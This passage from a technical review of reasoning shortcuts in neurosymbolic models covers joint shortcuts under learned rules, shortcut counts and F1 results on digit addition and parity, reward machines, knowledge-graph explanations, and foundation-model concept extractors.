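$n_i$ is the number of values that concept $i$ can take, and $m_\xi$ is the number of concepts with $\xi$ values. For XOR, there are two ways to order the concepts and two ways to name the values of each, so 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 pairs of concept map and rule are relabellings. An extractor that reads the whole image has 256 possible maps, and there are 16 possible rules. Of these 4,096 pairs, 168 fit every label. Subtracting the 8 relabellings leaves 160 joint shortcuts, compared with 15 shortcuts when the rule is fixed. For the stop rule, the number rises from 26 to 208 when the rule is also learned.

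However, some ordinary shortcuts are not joint shortcuts. Inverting both digits is a shortcut if the XOR rule and its names are fixed, but it is one of the eight relabellings if people name the concepts afterwards. Marconato and colleagues write in their 2026 overview that every reasoning shortcut can also be viewed as a joint one, but that claim is too strong under this definition. If the extractor reads each digit separately, XOR has no joint shortcuts, because each output can only copy its digit or invert it.

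Bortolotti and colleagues extended their counting program to joint shortcuts and applied it to the parity task, in which the label gives only whether the sum of two digits is odd. With four digits, they found 63 ordinary shortcuts and about 111,000 joint ones. (Counting by hand for one shared classifier gives 31 and 55,296. The program's figures would fit if it also counted readings with the two digits exchanged.)

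The larger number exaggerates the danger because it counts rules separately even when they differ only on digit combinations that the extractor never predicts, as happens when a model merges digits. When Bortolotti and colleagues ignored those differences, only about 127 joint shortcuts remained. With eight digits, the corresponding figures were 262,000 ordinary shortcuts and 4.2 million joint ones, so learning the rule still adds many shortcuts that affect how the model works.

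### When labels determine both parts

The identifiability theorem for fixed rules extends to learned rules. If there are no joint shortcuts and the inference layer is suitable, every best-fitting model has the intended concepts and rule, up to relabelling. Ordinary addition has no joint shortcuts if the same classifier is used for both digits and the data contain every pair. If the classifier gave 4 and 9 the same output, the rule would receive identical concepts for 4 + 1 and 9 + 1, so it couldn't return 5 for one and 10 for the other. The same argument applies to any two digits, so the classifier must give each of the ten digits a different output. The labels then determine the rule for all 100 pairs of outputs.

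Keeping combinations apart does not always rule out shortcuts. On XOR, even with a perfect reconstruction penalty, an extractor that reads the whole image would have 24 fitting pairs, of which only 8 are relabellings. The other 16 include the model that stores the label in its second concept, which the penalty does not exclude because the original digits can still be worked out from the model's concepts.

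### The experiments

Bortolotti and colleagues trained several models on digit addition and parity without concept labels. Deep Symbolic Learning learns its rule as a table with an entry for each combination of concepts. They also tried a probabilistic version of it, and an ensemble based on BEARS with one learned rule and several extractors. The self-explaining network computes new concept weights for each image and is also trained to reconstruct the image. For these tasks, the concept bottleneck model has weights for pairs of digits because a linear layer can't express the rules.

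The table gives F1 scores averaged over five runs, after matching the learned concepts to the true ones. The rule score measures how well the learned rule does when given the true digits, renamed to match the model's outputs.

| Model | Addition: labels | Addition: digits | Addition: rule | Parity: labels | Parity: digits | Parity: rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| concept bottleneck | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
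| self-explaining network | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Deep Symbolic Learning | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.52 |
| probabilistic version | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| BEARS version | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.36 |

On parity, Deep Symbolic Learning and its probabilistic version had a collapse score of 0.80, which means they used two of their ten outputs. The even-or-odd shortcut described earlier would give a digit F1 of 0.07, the value observed. Two outputs give four combinations, so training determines only 4 of the table's 100 entries. The other 96 are arbitrary and will be right about half the time, which explains the rule scores near 0.5. DeepProbLog already misread about half the digits with the true rule (an F1 of 0.43), so learning the rule made an existing problem worse.

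The addition results support the theory less cleanly than they appear to, because the concept bottleneck model's scores depend on a small entropy term in its objective. The version in the table includes this term. Without it, the model still scored 0.98 on the labels, but its scores fell to 0.74 on the digits and 0.37 on the rule.

In the other variant, Bortolotti and colleagues kept the entropy term and labelled two of the ten digits. The model then classified 99% of digits correctly and got 98% of the sums right. But when its rule was given the true digits, it got only 59% of the sums right. This is probably because the layer normally receives probabilities and can exploit small differences between them, whereas the true digits enter it with full certainty.

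In a third task, a logical rule sorted computer-generated scenes of two to four objects into three classes. The concept bottleneck model scored 0.99 on the labels, 0.19 on the concepts and 0.01 on the rule.

### Labelling the concepts and the rule

Bortolotti and colleagues also removed every pair of an even digit followed by an odd one from the parity data. A model can fit the remaining pairs with the rule "odd only if the first digit is odd and the second is even", which gives the wrong answer for every removed pair. They then tried adding labels for the digits, labels for the rule, or both. To supply labels for the rule, they gave the inference layer the true digits and trained it on the correct answer.

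| Digits labelled | Rule labelled | Label F1, familiar pairs | Label F1, missing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| no | yes | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| yes | no | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| yes | yes | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Rule labels alone don't help because the extractor can still merge digits, and digit labels alone don't determine the rule for combinations that never occur. The result in the last row may be less impressive than it looks, because the implementation notes suggest that the rule examples covered every combination. If so, the model had already learned the right answers for the missing pairs.

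On the full parity task, concept labels improved all the scores, but reconstruction, entropy and contrastive learning didn't improve the concepts or the rule, even in combination. Contrastive learning did reduce collapse, and the 2026 overview recommends penalties of this kind, followed by renaming the concepts. These results cast doubt on that advice, because the concept scores didn't improve even though they already include the best renaming. The self-explaining network had the same problem in the parity results, with a collapse score of only 0.01 but a digit score of 0.49.

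### Tasks that unfold over time

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards instead of labels, and a reward may depend on everything the agent has done so far. *Neural Reward Machines* (2024), by Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, examines shortcuts in this setting. In one task, the agent must reach a pickaxe and a gem before going to a door, while always avoiding lava. The agent sees only images. A temporal logic formula describes the task, and an automaton, a diagram of states and transitions, tracks progress. A network must recognise the items so that the automaton moves to the right state. The network is trained only on the reward attached to each state.

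The pickaxe and the gem play the same role in this task, so the network can swap them without changing any reward. It can't merge them, because the automaton would then still require one more item after the agent had reached both.

Umili and colleagues developed an algorithm that finds all the shortcuts a temporal formula allows, over a thousand times faster than trying every map. It saves time by using common features of these automata, such as final states that the agent can't leave. According to the overview, the formulas that researchers commonly use allow extremely many shortcuts. These only renamed items, so they did no harm while the agent had a single task, but they can do harm when someone reuses the network for a new one. If the new task were to fetch only the gem, for example, a network that had swapped the names of the gem and the pickaxe would reward the agent for reaching the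 pickaxe.

Umili and Capobianco (2025) later learned the automaton from exploration data as well. They used shortcut detection to find symbols and states that the task doesn't require the agent to distinguish, then merged them to get a smaller automaton. Merging makes the agent easier to understand on that task, but it removes distinctions that a later task may require.

### Paths through a knowledge graph

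A knowledge graph stores facts as links between named items, such as a drug, a protein and a disease. In *MARS* (2024), DeLong and colleagues combine logical rules with a neural network to explain how drugs work. Given a drug and an effect, their system finds a path of links between the two, which serves as the explanation. They tested it on MoA-net, a graph they built for this purpose.

The system's interpretable features showed that its predictions often depended on degree, the number of links an item has, rather than on the rules representing biological knowledge. A heavily studied protein may link to hundreds of other items, so a path can run through it even if it has nothing to do with the drug's effect. A chemist who trusted such a path might spend months studying the wrong protein.

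DeLong and colleagues observed this in a working system and call it a reasoning shortcut, but it doesn't fit the formal definition used for image classifiers. The items in the graph already have names, so the system can't mistake one protein for another the way an extractor mistakes a pedestrian for a red light. The error is in how the system chooses among correctly named items. This is closer to reliance on a spurious feature, or to a joint shortcut with correct concepts and a wrong rule.

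### Foundation models as concept extractors

One way to try to avoid shortcuts is to use a foundation model to recognise the concepts. Marconato and colleagues consider it plausible that pretraining already provides two of the remedies, concept labels and training on many tasks. For example, a model probably has to separate basic properties such as colour and shape to match huge numbers of images with their captions. This argument is based on how the models learn, and the overview reports no shortcut counts or measurements to support it.

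The overview also cites two 2025 studies, by Debole and colleagues and by Wüst and colleagues, in which vision-language models failed to identify some basic visual concepts. Newer models may do better. In any case, a wrong concept is not necessarily a shortcut. If the foundation model is frozen, meaning the builder doesn't train it on the task, its mistakes can't result from fitting the task's labels. They are ordinary recognition errors, and some will lead to wrong decisions that the builder can notice.

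If the builder instead fine-tunes the model on decisions through fixed rules, the theory applies as it does to any other extractor. The stop rule has the same 26 shortcuts however large the network is. Pretraining changes where training starts, and the gradient under the stop rule favours whichever hazard the model already assigns a higher probability. Good pretraining should therefore make shortcuts less likely, but the labels still can't rule them out.

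### When the model invents its own symbols

A language model can also replace the whole system. Given a task, it chooses the concepts, writes a program that uses them, and fills in their values. According to the overview, Stein and colleagues (2025) found that models prompted in this way sometimes produce symbols that don't match the input and still reach high accuracy. They call these symbol hallucinations. Marconato and colleagues treat the link between these hallucinations and reasoning shortcuts as an analogy, because the hallucinations don't come from an ambiguity in fixed rules.

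The formal definition needs a fixed list of true concepts, a list of predicted concepts and a map between them. If a language model uses `pedestrian` in one program and `obstacle_ahead` in the next, there is no single map to count or compare with the identity. According to the overview, even the simpler case, where the model's concept list is fixed but differs from the true one, remains unexplored. A builder can still check individual symbols, for example by having people annotate 200 images for `pedestrian` and comparing their answers with the model's values. This would reveal a wrong meaning, but it couldn't show how many other wrong meanings would fit the same answers.

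Research on question answering uses "reasoning shortcut" in another sense. Jiang and Bansal (2019) studied questions that require combining several facts. The overview gives the example of asking in which city of the Orange Free State the author of *The Lord of the Rings* was born. A model is meant to identify the author as Tolkien and then find his birthplace, Bloemfontein. It can get the same answer by matching "Orange Free State" to a passage that mentions Bloemfontein, without identifying the author. Jiang and Bansal found that models trained on certain datasets often took such shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues suggest that these cases may resemble joint shortcuts in which the concepts are right and the learned rule is wrong, but nobody has yet made the connection precise.
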